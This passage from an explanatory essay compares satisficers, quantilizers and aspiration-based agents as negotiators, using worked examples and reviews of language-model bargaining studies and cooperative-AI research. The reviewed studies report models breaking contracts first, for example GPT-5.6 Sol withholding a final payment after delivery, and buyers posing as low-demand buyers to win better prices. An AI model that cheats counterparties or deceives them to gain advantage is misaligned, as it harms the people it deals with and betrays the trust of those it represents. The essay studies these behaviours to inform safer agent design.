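Each quantilizer makes the hard demand at most ten times as often as people do, but two quantilizers can both make it in the same negotiation 100 times as often as two people do. If a developer tested the agents only against people, each reduction in q would improve the results, but the agents would then fail completely against each other. *Embedded Agency* warns about adjustments like this, which seem to improve performance while raising the risk of a failure that may be sudden.

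The agents could instead rank demands by how well they do against other quantilizers. A demand of 0.6 would then be worthless if the other side always made it too, so the agents would avoid guaranteed failure. But with q = 0.1 they would be in much the same position as maximizers, who in one equilibrium demand 0.6 a third of the time and fail 11% of the time. Milder quantilizers, with q = 0.5, do better because they can't demand 0.6 more than 20% of the time.

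### Negotiations with several rounds

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the same problem arises in a negotiation with several rounds. Suppose that 10% of people escalate in each of three rounds, independently of what they did before. Only one person in 1,000 escalates all three times. An agent that quantilizes over complete plans with q = 0.1 does so in at most 1% of negotiations. If it quantilizes each round separately, it can make escalation 10 times as likely in each round. Escalating all three times can then become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely, so the agent may do it in every negotiation.

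To keep the overall factor at 10, the agent would need a q of about 0.46 in each of three rounds, or about 0.79 in each of ten. In a long negotiation it would therefore do little more than imitate people. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of rounds.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes an efficient method for problems with many steps. It models them as Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which each action leads to the next situation with fixed probabilities. The method generalizes quantilization for repeated games in which the harm done in each round is independent of the other rounds. Both conditions are doubtful in bargaining. An opponent that learns doesn't respond with fixed probabilities, and a third threat may start a war only because there were two before it.

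### Best-of-n sampling and penalized training

Language-model developers already use two techniques that resemble quantilizing. One is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model generates n answers and a scoring system picks the best. An answer can be picked only if the model generates it, so sampling n times makes any answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. Best-of-10 sampling therefore has the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer.

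Best-of-10 sampling behaves differently from a 0.1-quantilizer within that limit. If people make a hard demand 10% of the time and it gets the highest score, a best-of-10 agent will make it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the demand game above, two such agents would fail to agree about 42% of the time, while two 0.1-quantilizers would always make the hard demand and so always fail.

The second technique is to train a model for a high score while penalizing its distance from a base model. The usual measure of distance averages the logarithm of how much likelier the trained model makes each action it takes. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal result makes each action likelier in proportion to

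e^(score/β).

This puts no fixed limit on how much more likely any one action can become. Suppose a threat has a base probability of 0.1% and scores 1, while everything else scores 0.4. With β = 0.2, the trained model makes the threat about 2% of the time. With β = 0.1, this rises to 29%, compared with at most 1% for a 0.1-quantilizer. Yet the model's average distance from the base model is then only 1.4, while a 0.1-quantilizer's can be as high as 2.3. A small average distance can therefore accompany a large increase in the probability of a rare, dangerous action.

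Carey similarly warns about methods that add a reward for imitation to the main objective and then choose the single best action. When there are very many possible actions, these methods can cause arbitrarily large harm that their objective doesn't measure.

### Aiming for an amount

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project on AI agents that don't maximize, hosted at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Its agents have a target range, called an aspiration, for something measurable. For example, a system that manages the climate might aim to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Unlike satisficers, these agents don't treat more as better.

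The simplest version aims for an exact average. In *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, the agent works out the lowest and highest average it could get after each action. It then picks actions that keep its target within reach and, after each step, adjusts the target based on what has happened.

Suppose a negotiator aims for an average of 0.45 of a pie and has three possible opening moves:

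| Opening move | What happens next | Possible averages |
|---|---|---|
| Make a mild offer | It can settle for anything from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Threaten | 80% of the time it can settle for anything from 0.5 to 0.7, otherwise the talks fail | 0.4 to 0.56 |
| Walk away | It gets nothing | 0 |

If it makes a mild offer, its target stays at 0.45. If it threatens, the target of 0.45 lies 31% of the way from 0.4 to 0.56, so the agent moves 31% of the way from 0.5 to 0.7 and gets a new target of 0.5625 if the threat works. Since the threat works 80% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 0.5625 = 0.45. The post applies the same calculation to every later step to prove that the agent hits its target on average if its model of the world is correct and the target was attainable at the start.

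Both openings meet the target, but the threat causes one negotiation in five to fail. The agent could meet the target in an even worse way by threatening and then demanding as much as possible in 80% of negotiations, for an average of 0.56, and walking away from the other 20%. Its overall average would again be 0.45, but 36% of its negotiations would fail. The post gives a similar example of a system that has to restore the pre-industrial climate and randomizes between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

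An exact target can also rule out deals that are too good. With a target of 0.2, the negotiator can't just make a mild offer, because it would then average at least 0.3, but it could meet the target by walking away a third of the time. A target range avoids this if its upper end is the highest average the agent could get, because the goal is then to get at least a certain amount.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that an aspiration-based agent starts as a kind of satisficer. As the agent passes its aspiration range from step to step, the upper end may fall below the most it could still get. It then avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would.

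The guarantee has the same weakness against opponents as the quantilizer's. If opponents learn to give in to threats only half the time, the threatening plan averages 0.28 instead of 0.45.

### Can a safety criterion choose the lower-risk demand?

Unlike near-maximizers, aspiration-based agents have a second set of criteria for choosing among the actions that meet the target. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria but advise against following any of them strictly, because that would bring back the dangers of maximizing. Instead, the agent chooses at random but favours actions that score better on the criteria.

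One criterion is to keep the variance of the result low. In the example, the mild offer always gives 0.45, while the threat gives either 0.5625 or nothing, so this criterion favours the mild offer. Among demands with the same average result, it would generally favour those with a lower risk of breakdown.

*Disordering potential* is less reliable in bargaining. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future, and it is supposed to keep the agent away from situations where a malfunction could do a lot of damage. But suppose the agent's model of the world ends when talks fail. After a mild offer, the agent can always choose among n possible settlements, which gives a score of log n. After a threat, it has that choice only 80% of the time, but uncertainty about whether the threat works adds 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5 + 0.8 × log n. A lower score counts as safer, so the mild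 offer looks safer if there are up to 12 possible settlements, and the threat looks safer if there are 13 or more. With 13 or more, the agent would favour the threat because a breakdown leaves it with nothing to disrupt. A model that included what happens after a breakdown, such as a strike or a war, could reverse this.

Dima and colleagues also suggest staying close to a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people. Like a quantilizer, an agent that does this is only as cautious as the people it learned from.

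The most direct solution is to give these agents an additional target that limits the probability of a breakdown. Their design allows several targets at once, including limits on the probability of unwanted events. In the example of the threatening state, the highest possible average gain was 0.028, but suppose the state only needs at least 0.02. Any demand between 0.035 and 0.115 meets this target, with the risk of a fight rising from 17% to 58% across that range. If the state must also keep the risk to at most 25%, it can demand no more than 0.05.

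This supplies the direction that tolerance lacks, but most of the safety comes from the limit on breakdowns. A maximizer with the same limit would demand 0.05, for an average gain of 0.025 and a 25% risk. The aspiration-based agent may choose a lower, safer demand, but it doesn't have to. Both agents also need a good estimate of how likely the other side is to walk out, which is hard to get when reservation values are hidden.

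Simple criteria meant to prevent extreme actions can also produce them. Heitzig's team considered an agent that had to collect 14 apples in a week and could pick at most six a day. Under one criterion, the agent picked six apples on each of the first two days. Under another, it did almost nothing until the end of the week and then picked six a day. Neither criterion took later steps into account, so the team turned to criteria that do. An agent that followed the second pattern in a negotiation would hardly bargain until just before the deadline.

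### What the tests found

Before the team worked on planning with a known model, a two-month internship project supervised by Heitzig tried to train aspiration-based agents by adapting Q-learning. The simplest agent aimed at each step for a value a fixed fraction of the way from its worst available action to its best. This kept it from maximizing, but the fraction didn't reliably determine the total reward. The total rose in proportion to the fraction in a simple task with several slot machines, but seemed to rise with the square of the fraction in a boat-racing task.

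A second version passed a target for the whole task from step to step. It showed promise with the slot machines but did poorly in more complex tasks. An aspiration-based learner needs accurate estimates of the best and worst it could get, because it uses them to adjust its target, whereas an ordinary Q-learner can do well with inaccurate estimates as long as it ranks the best action first. Early in training, the aspiration-based agents underestimated what they could get, which pushed them towards maximizing actions. A negotiating agent with the same flaw might bargain hardest when it knew least about the other side. Subtracting what the agent had already received from its target worked more steadily, although this can leave the agent with a target it can't reach.

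Dima and colleagues are more optimistic about learning, and report that preliminary experiments with a single target suggest it is viable. Their own method assumes the agent already knows how likely each consequence of its actions is, and their numerical tests measured how quickly it could find suitable policies in random decision trees.

There seem to be no published experiments in which quantilizers or SatisfIA's agents bargain with each other or with maximizers. The internship project listed multi-agent tests, with and without maximizers, as future work. Any claim about how often these designs would reach agreement is therefore based on calculations like the ones above.

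Developers may also be reluctant to use satisficers or quantilizers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that their safety benefits are not worth the significant loss of performance, because they restrict an agent's planning in everything it does. This judgement is about general-purpose systems and may be too pessimistic for negotiations like the threatening state's, where an agent can make its risk much lower while giving up very little. But a developer could get that benefit by limiting breakdowns, without restricting the rest of the agent's planning.

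## Do language-model agents bargain like satisficers?

Companies already let language models negotiate for them. Walmart, for example, uses agents built on such models to agree contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). Nobody designed these models to satisfice, and experimenters usually instruct them to earn as much as they can. Yet they reach a deal almost every time and often accept less than they could have got, as a satisficer with a low aspiration would. They may instead do this because their training has made them agreeable, or because they make mistakes. No experiment has separated all three explanations, but the results fit simple satisficing badly.

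### Three reasons to accept an offer

Suppose an agent sells an object for a client whose reservation value is 50. A buyer offers 80 and the agent accepts, although the buyer would have paid 95. The agent may be a satisficer with an aspiration level of 75. It may have learned in training to go along with what people propose. Or it may have miscalculated what the object is worth.

A single acceptance doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but responses to other offers could. The satisficer refuses an offer of 60, while the agreeable agent probably still accepts it. An agent that accepts 45 has either miscalculated or can't refuse anything. Another test is to tell the agent that a different buyer will probably offer 95 tomorrow. A maximizer would usually wait, whereas a satisficer would still take the 80. None of the experiments described here includes this last test, though a few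 come close.

### A trading game with people, models and calculating agents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a purpose-built program. Both language models were versions from May 2024, so the results are dated.

Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player privately valued a chip of any other colour at between $0.10 and $1. Each player had three turns to propose a swap, which either of the others could accept. People played only with other people and could keep their gains from one of their two games. Each kind of artificial agent played only with its own kind.

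The program, which Qian and colleagues call a Bayesian agent, keeps a list of values the other players might place on their chips. It removes values that are inconsistent with the trades they accept or refuse, then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain. For example, an agent that values red chips at $0.90 could offer nine green chips for ten red ones. It would gain $4.50 if somebody accepted, and at the start of the game there is a 63% chance that at least one other player would profit from the swap. If it offered ten green chips for six red ones, that chance would rise to 97%, but the gain would fall to $0.40.

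The Bayesian agents made demands like the first of these, and the other players often refused. The Bayesian agents still realized 74–80% of the highest possible surplus, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o realized 54–69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42–45%. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips. The models usually made concessions, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted.

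These concessions don't look like satisficing. Both models were more likely than people to propose trades that would have left them worse off, and a satisficer that calculates its payoffs correctly has no reason to do that. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations, passivity, or a learned dislike of unequal outcomes could explain this behavior, but they didn't test these explanations.

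When the models accept trades, they behave more like satisficers. Qian and colleagues reviewed each game to see whether a player who took a profitable trade had lost a better one by doing so. In one case, a player gained $1.80 by giving up nine red chips. On the next turn, someone offered a swap worth $2.00, but it required ten red chips and the player had only one left. GPT-4o often lost better trades this way because it committed its chips early.

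This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether an agent ignores better offers still to come, but it relies on hindsight. A maximizer might also have taken the $1.80 if it had no reason to expect $2.00. The Bayesian agents, which earned the most, bargained hard when proposing but accepted every trade that brought them any immediate gain, which makes them satisficers with a margin of zero when responding.

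However, a hard demand carried little risk in this game, because a refusal used up the proposer's turn but didn't end the talks. The Bayesian agents were also right to assume that the others would accept any profitable trade, because they played only with each other. People often turn down offers they consider unfair, so the same demands might have done worse against them.

### Supply contracts on slightly wrong terms

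Liang and Xu used newer models and could measure how much surplus each kind of failure cost. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the seller thinks both are equally likely. They take turns offering a quantity and a total payment, and get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds. The quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment divides it. The best quantities are 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low, which produce expected surpluses of about $2,161 and $961.

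Nine models negotiated with copies of themselves, 2,160 times in all. They agreed in 98.9% of cases and realized 95.4% of the possible surplus. The flagship models were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, the best their companies offered around the end of 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. Two of the three baseline models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, date from 2024, and their results are history. The losses, in percentage points of the possible surplus, were:

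| Models | Failed deals | Loss-making deals | Poor terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Mid-tier | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3.43 | 3.59 |
| Baseline | 3.19 | 1.65 | 4.13 | 8.98 |

Loss-making deals are the clearest errors, because the models had instructions to refuse them. Such deals made up 36% of GPT-4o-mini's agreements and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, while the flagship models never made or accepted one. In one example, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and treated the deal as slightly profitable, although its expected revenue was only $2,161.

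Liang and Xu say that the models often settle for "good-enough outcomes" instead of refining the terms. This is how they interpret the surplus lost when contracts set the wrong quantity, but they didn't test it, and other explanations fit at least as well. If a buyer with high demand orders 70 units instead of 80, the surplus falls by about 5%. In 39% of the high-demand contracts, the buyer ordered at least 5% too little, and it hardly ever ordered too much.

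A buyer may order too little on purpose, posing as a low-demand buyer in the hope of a better price, much as Chatterjee and Samuelson's buyers bid less than the object is worth to them. If so, part of the loss comes from trying to get more. Liang and Xu found signs of such posing in the private reasoning of high-demand buyers at an average rate of 14% per negotiation, compared with 1% for low-demand buyers.

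A satisficer could also order too little by accepting the seller's opening offer, which averaged about 60 units because the seller didn't know the demand. If so, the shortfall should be larger when the seller opens. But high-demand buyers averaged 74.4 units when the seller opened and 74.3 when they opened themselves, which counts against this explanation.

The flagships also bargained for longer than the baseline models, averaging 3.25 rounds instead of 2.75. In theory, ideal bargainers would have needed only 1.25. The flagships clearly weren't just taking the first profitable offer, but they could still have been satisficing, since a satisficer with a high aspiration might also hold out.

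### Do the models respond to the cost of waiting?

Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing for a fixed threshold. Liang and Xu told each model how quickly both sides' payoffs would shrink with delay. If payoffs shrink faster, a maximizer should accept less because it has less to gain from refusing, while a satisficer with a fixed monetary threshold should keep asking for the same amount.

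When each round of delay took 60% of the buyer's payoff but only 10% of the seller's, theory predicted that the buyer would get 13% of the surplus. When these losses were reversed, it predicted 91%. Language-model buyers got 40% and 71%, so their share changed in the predicted direction but only about two-fifths as much as predicted. When Liang and Xu changed the game so that delay no longer reduced payoffs, the average negotiation grew from 3.4 rounds to 4.0.

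The models therefore took some account of what they would lose by waiting, which satisficers with a fixed threshold wouldn't do. They could still be satisficers that adjust their aspirations to the situation. Two agents that each aspire to a little under half, and adjust only slightly for patience, would also produce divisions closer to equal than theory predicts. Agents that have learned to regard equal divisions as fair would do the same, as would agents that understand which way patience should shift the division but can't calculate by how much.

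### When stronger or harder models meet softer ones

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. As the seller, GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the surplus and made an average profit of $931. When the models swapped roles, GPT-5-mini kept 48% and made $680. GPT-5.2 held out an average of 0.43 rounds longer as a seller, and it didn't lose any deals by doing so, since all 480 negotiations between the two models ended in agreement.

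Which company made a model mattered about as much as how strong the model was. All 1,440 negotiations between the three flagships also ended in agreement. Gemini-3-Pro typically opened these by claiming 82–92% of the surplus, but it finished with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max got about 60% as a buyer but only 27% as a seller.

Of all the models, Qwen3-Max as a seller looks most like a satisficer with a low aspiration. It tended to make passive counter-offers based on its costs plus a margin.

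Qwen3-Max's softness didn't produce more agreements, because the other pairs always agreed too. It didn't produce more surplus either. The pairs realized 92–94% of the possible surplus when Qwen3-Max was the seller, but over 98% when it was the buyer. Qwen3-Max did sell faster, in 2.2 to 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 4.1 to 4.7 when the other two sold to it. But it earned about $390 per deal as a seller, compared with about $600 for the others. The time saved would make up the difference only if each round of delay cost nearly a fifth of a deal's value.

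Hard bargaining was unusually safe in these experiments because both sides knew that a profitable deal existed, neither had another offer, and a refusal didn't end the talks before the tenth round. The near-perfect agreement rates are therefore poor evidence about negotiations where the parties don't know whether a profitable deal exists, or where one of them may walk out after an aggressive demand.

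Models of unequal strength have also traded real goods in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude models bought and sold belongings for the company's employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees took part for a week in December 2025, each with $100 to spend. TechWyse's *Anthropic’s Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers* describes four parallel markets. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

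The stronger model sold for more and bought for less, but The Decoder reports that employees with the weaker one, Haiku 4.5, didn't notice they were losing out. Haiku 4.5 may have tried just as hard and bargained less well, so its worse results needn't mean that it was satisficing. The employees' failure to notice is another sign that a client's satisfaction is a poor test of an agent.

### The first offer and the better offer

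The order in which offers arrive affects which one a language model accepts, as it does for Simon's house seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. When customers' agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, they favoured the first proposal they received. In such a market, a business may gain more from replying quickly than from making a better offer.

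A satisficer would favour the first proposal if it was good enough, but so would an agent that could see all the proposals and mistakenly gave too much weight to the first. An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the first proposal unacceptable. A satisficer would then take the next good one, while a biased agent would still choose the first too often. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

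Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, looked for the opposite mistake: refusing a good offer and then accepting a worse one. They used Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. One model played a customer with $200 to spend and another played a caterer. The two had up to 50 rounds to write a contract in ordinary language for regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup over eleven weeks. In some versions, ingredient prices changed at random, deliveries to the caterer fell short and food spoiled. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations.

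For each agreement, Sajja and Zimmermann checked whether either party had passed over an earlier, workable offer that was worth more to it than the final contract. Depending on the model, customers had done so in 0–28% of agreements and caterers in 14–32%.

A satisficer with a fixed threshold and a correct idea of what each offer is worth would never refuse an offer and later accept a worse one, because everything it refuses is below its threshold and everything it accepts is at or above it. So the caterers, at least, weren't all this simple kind of satisficer. A satisficer whose aspiration falls over time could do it, for example by refusing 0.55 of a pie while it wants 0.6 and accepting 0.5 later. A maximizer could do it too, if it held out for a better offer that never came. The models may also have made mistakes, because they had to work out the value of each contract from its terms and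 the risks of carrying it out.

### A simple satisficing program against models from 2026

Sajja and Zimmermann also wrote a program that negotiates with a falling aspiration level. It starts with a high target, which falls towards its reservation value as the deadline approaches. After t of T turns, the target is

reservation value + (opening target − reservation value) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/5)).

If the opening target is 100 above the reservation value and the deadline is 100 turns away, the target falls to 60 above the reservation value after one turn, 37 after ten and 13 after fifty. The program accepts any offer that meets its current target. Otherwise, it looks for a contract worth slightly more to it than the target and proposes that. It has information only about its own costs or preferences, and it estimates the value of a contract with a fairly crude formula.

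Two copies of this program generally reached better contracts than the language models did, and the gap grew as the game became less predictable. In one of the two most unpredictable versions, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both parties on average. The program's results showed that such contracts were possible without either side revealing its private information.

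This is the best evidence in these experiments that satisficers can bargain well, but the comparison favours the program. Sajja and Zimmermann ran it with many reservation values and plotted only the best contracts it reached, excluding any that the caterer had less than a 95% chance of fulfilling, whereas they represented each pairing of models by the average of three contracts. The program also had a formula for valuing contracts, which may explain its better results more than satisficing does.

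Across all the versions, 15% of the models' contracts left at least one party worse off than no deal. This looks more like error than satisficing, since no sensible aspiration level lies below the reservation value. These contracts were concentrated in the two most unpredictable versions, where contracts were hardest to value. Agreeableness could also have contributed, because an agent that always concedes slightly too much is most likely to end up worse off than with no deal where there is the least surplus to share.

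The models also left out terms for what should happen if a delivery fell short, such as letting the caterer make up for it the following week. Such terms could have made both parties better off. This resembles two satisficers settling on a compromise before they find a better deal. But when Sajja and Zimmermann prompted the models to include such terms, the models added them without making the contracts much more reliable. At least part of the models' difficulty seems to have been designing good terms, which a higher aspiration wouldn't necessarily fix.

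### How agreeable are the models?

Kirshner and colleagues (2026), as described by Liang and Xu, found that language models are more oriented towards agreement than people are, which raises efficiency but may also lead to more unequal deals. Chen and Huang (2026) found that models negotiating with people as suppliers bargained stably only once someone had set them a minimum profit. Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn of odd behaviour and financial losses when models bargain in consumer settings.

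The way the models talk can also affect the result. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran a competition with 182,812 negotiations between agents using prompts written by 286 people. Liang and Xu report that warm language influenced the outcomes of these open-ended conversations. But in Liang and Xu's own experiment, the models still agreed 96.4% of the time when they could exchange only numbers, and the differences between companies' models persisted, so warm language can't be the whole explanation.

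A general tendency to accommodate doesn't explain who concedes, either. If training had made all the models equally accommodating, they should have conceded in similar ways. But when models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max gave away most of the surplus as a seller but not as a buyer. Liang and Xu don't know which differences in training cause these patterns.

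The models from 2026 were also much less accommodating once they had a contract. In a separate test, Sajja and Zimmermann gave them 180 ready-made contracts to carry out with a program that kept its side of the deal for as long as they kept theirs. The models broke the contract first in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol in the customer's role did so most often, usually by withholding the final payment after the caterer had delivered everything. It ended with $366 on average, including its unspent budget, compared with $344 for a program that honoured its contracts.

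An agent content with a good enough deal would have had little reason to cheat for another $22 unless the contract offered less than it aspired to, and an agreeable agent wouldn't have wanted to cheat. The standard prompts told the models to maximize their own utility, and the models seem to have followed that instruction more closely when it meant withholding a payment than when it meant bargaining over terms. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models not to break the contract first, or gave them reasons to protect a continuing relationship, the rate fell to 3–13%. Telling models to stop at a good enough deal might change how they bargain just as much. Liang and Xu varied many other parts of their prompts but didn't try this instruction.

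## Can tolerance be protected from exploitation, and would anyone keep it?

Whether a negotiating agent benefits from being tolerant depends on its partner. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's trading game, two honest traders gain 0.083 each on average and two maximizers 0.070 each, but a maximizer that recognizes an honest partner gains 0.111 and leaves the honest trader 0.037. An agent could try to prevent this by being tolerant only towards some partners, or by making hard demands unprofitable. Even if such defences work, the agent may not stay tolerant, and its owner may prefer a tougher one.

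### Tolerance only for the tolerant

*Conditional tolerance* means accepting a good-enough deal from partners that do the same, and bargaining harder with everyone else. In the trading game, a conditional satisficer names its true value if its partner will too, and otherwise bargains like a maximizer. A maximizer gets 0.070 from it, while another conditional satisficer gets 0.083, so a partner no longer gains by bargaining hard.

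The agent has to tell satisficers from maximizers. Suppose conditional satisficers always recognize each other, but a maximizer passes as one of them with probability f and then collects 0.111. The maximizer can expect 0.070 + 0.041f, which exceeds the 0.083 that satisficers get with each other if f is above about 32%. If satisficers also fail to recognize each other in one negotiation out of ten, and then bargain like maximizers, the threshold falls to about 29%. A fairly unreliable test is therefore good enough in this game, but games where exploiters gain more would require a better one.

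A good record is weak evidence, because a maximizer can behave well in small deals to gain an advantage in a large one. Programs that can read each other's code have better evidence. In 1984, the economist Preston McAfee described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it, but it also defects against a program that differs from it by a single character.

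*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that search for proofs about each other instead of comparing code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement that they both cooperate meets Löb's condition.

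LaVictoire and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone. A conditional satisficer could likewise be designed to exploit partners whose tolerance is unconditional.

Such proofs are practical for short programs. An agent built on a large neural network has no short code to check, so its partners would have to rely on tests, its past behavior or an outside auditor.

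### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

An agent that can't inspect its partner can still answer offers in a way that makes greed unprofitable. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, recommends accepting an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would in the bargain the agent considers fair.

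In his example, two players face a prisoner's dilemma four times. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One player offers to cooperate three times and defect once if the other always cooperates, which would give the proposer 14 and the other 9. Although 9 is better than 8, a player known to accept such offers will get nothing better. But suppose the proposer sincerely believes that 13 for itself and 11 for the other is fair. The other player could then agree to 11 for the proposer and 10 for itself. The proposer gets less than the 12 it would have got from an equal deal, so it doesn't gain from its self-serving idea of fairness, and both still do better than 8.

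An agent facing a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can apply the principle by refusing at random. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, the responder considers 50 fair, and the proposer wants to keep 60. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the proposer expects 5/6 × 60 = 50, the same as from a fair offer. If the probability is slightly lower, the proposer loses by asking for more than 50. In general, the responder accepts a demand for x with a probability just under 50/x.

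| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Responder's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Always accepts | 50 |
| 55 | 91% | 40.9 |
| 60 | 83% | 33.3 |
| 75 | 67% | 16.7 |
| 90 | 56% | 5.6 |

A satisficer with an aspiration of 50 would refuse all of these offers except the first, and one with an aspiration of 40 would always let the proposer keep 60. The random rule saves five-sixths of the deals with proposers who honestly think 60 is fair, without rewarding those who only pretend to.

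The rule deters proposers only if they know about it and believe the responder will follow it. A responder that refuses an offer of 40 gives up 40, so an agent that thinks only about the current deal would accept. The rule also assumes that a refused proposer has no one else to bargain with, and Yudkowsky warns that the agent must take the other side's alternatives into account. If the proposer can make the same demand of another responder without losing anything, it will get its 60 after 1.2 attempts on average.

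An agent that accepts every offer harms other responders as well as itself, because those following the rule must then refuse more often. Suppose half of all responders always let the proposer keep 60, and proposers can't tell which ones. The other half must then accept this demand no more than two-thirds of the time to make it unprofitable, so they refuse a third of such offers instead of a sixth. If more than five-sixths of responders always accept, the rest can't deter the demand even by always refusing.

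In the discussion below the post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule. Each party names a division it considers fair, and each gets the share the other assigned to it. If the responder names 50–50 and the proposer names 60–40 in its own favour, the proposer gets 50 and the responder 40. This wastes 10, whereas random refusal wastes almost 17 on average. Neither party can gain by claiming more for itself, because its claim only affects what the other gets. But for the same reason, a party loses nothing by assigning the other zero. Another commenter pointed out that a spiteful agent would do that, and that even a tiny penalty for unfair demands, as under Yudkowsky's principle, would prevent it.

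*Cooperative Oracles* states the principle more formally, giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes where it doesn't feel exploited. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent has some way of deciding what is fair. If the agents' ideas of fairness are far apart, the rule prevents exploitation, but the agents miss many deals.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Agents designed to cooperate can fail for this reason. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues (2021) trained learning agents to pursue a *welfare function*, a formula that ranks outcomes for both players together, and to punish partners who cheated. Some agents aimed for the highest total payoff, while others aimed for a high total minus a penalty for inequality.

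In one of the games, two agents move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. They must move onto a Cooperation coin together to take it, and it benefits one more than the other. Only one of the agents can take the Disagreement coin, and it does so alone. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff. An agent that dislikes inequality would sometimes let the worse-off player take a Disagreement coin without punishing it.

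Stastny and colleagues scored the results from 0 (complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions). Two separately trained agents that both aimed for the highest total scored 0.82. When one of these agents met one that disliked inequality, the score was 0.12. The agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated.

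Other agents in the study are flexible, each with a list of more than one welfare function it accepts. If a flexible agent finds its partner following a different function on that list, it picks again at random from the list instead of punishing the partner. An agent that aimed only for the highest total scored 0.69 with a flexible partner, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. Pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common.

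The drawback is that an agent that accepts both welfare functions will end up following the inequality-averse one if its partner accepts nothing else. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between being exploitable and cooperating robustly, and they give a theoretical reason for it. Suppose there are two equilibria: Ann's idea of fairness gives her 4 and Bill 2, and Bill's gives her 2 and him 4. If each insists on their own idea, Bill gets at most 2, because he can't gain by departing from Ann's equilibrium. If Ann changes her behaviour so that an insistent Bill gets more than 2, he has a reason to insist.

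Yudkowsky's rule respects the same limit, since a proposer who insists on 60 can expect no more than 50, the share the responder considers fair. The flexible agents exceed the limit, but a stubborn partner can push them only as far as the least favourable idea of fairness on their list, so the list works like an aspiration level that can fall only so far. In these experiments, the agents knew each other's payoffs and chose from two welfare functions supplied by their designers. An agent that had to guess what its partner wanted would find it harder to tell honest disagreement from an attempt to exploit it.

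### Maximizers that renegotiate

Agents might also be able to avoid terrible outcomes without settling for less. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed doing this through safe Pareto improvements, which leave no agent worse off. For example, two states that would fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. In Fearon's example, this raises each state's expected share from 0.4 to 0.5. A stronger state would keep its better odds in the lottery.

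In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked whether maximizers would choose such improvements for themselves. In one of their examples, two people send AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they don't meet, they get nothing. The assistants' programs can read each other's code. If each person thinks the other's program will probably give in to one that never yields, both send unyielding programs and the meeting doesn't happen.

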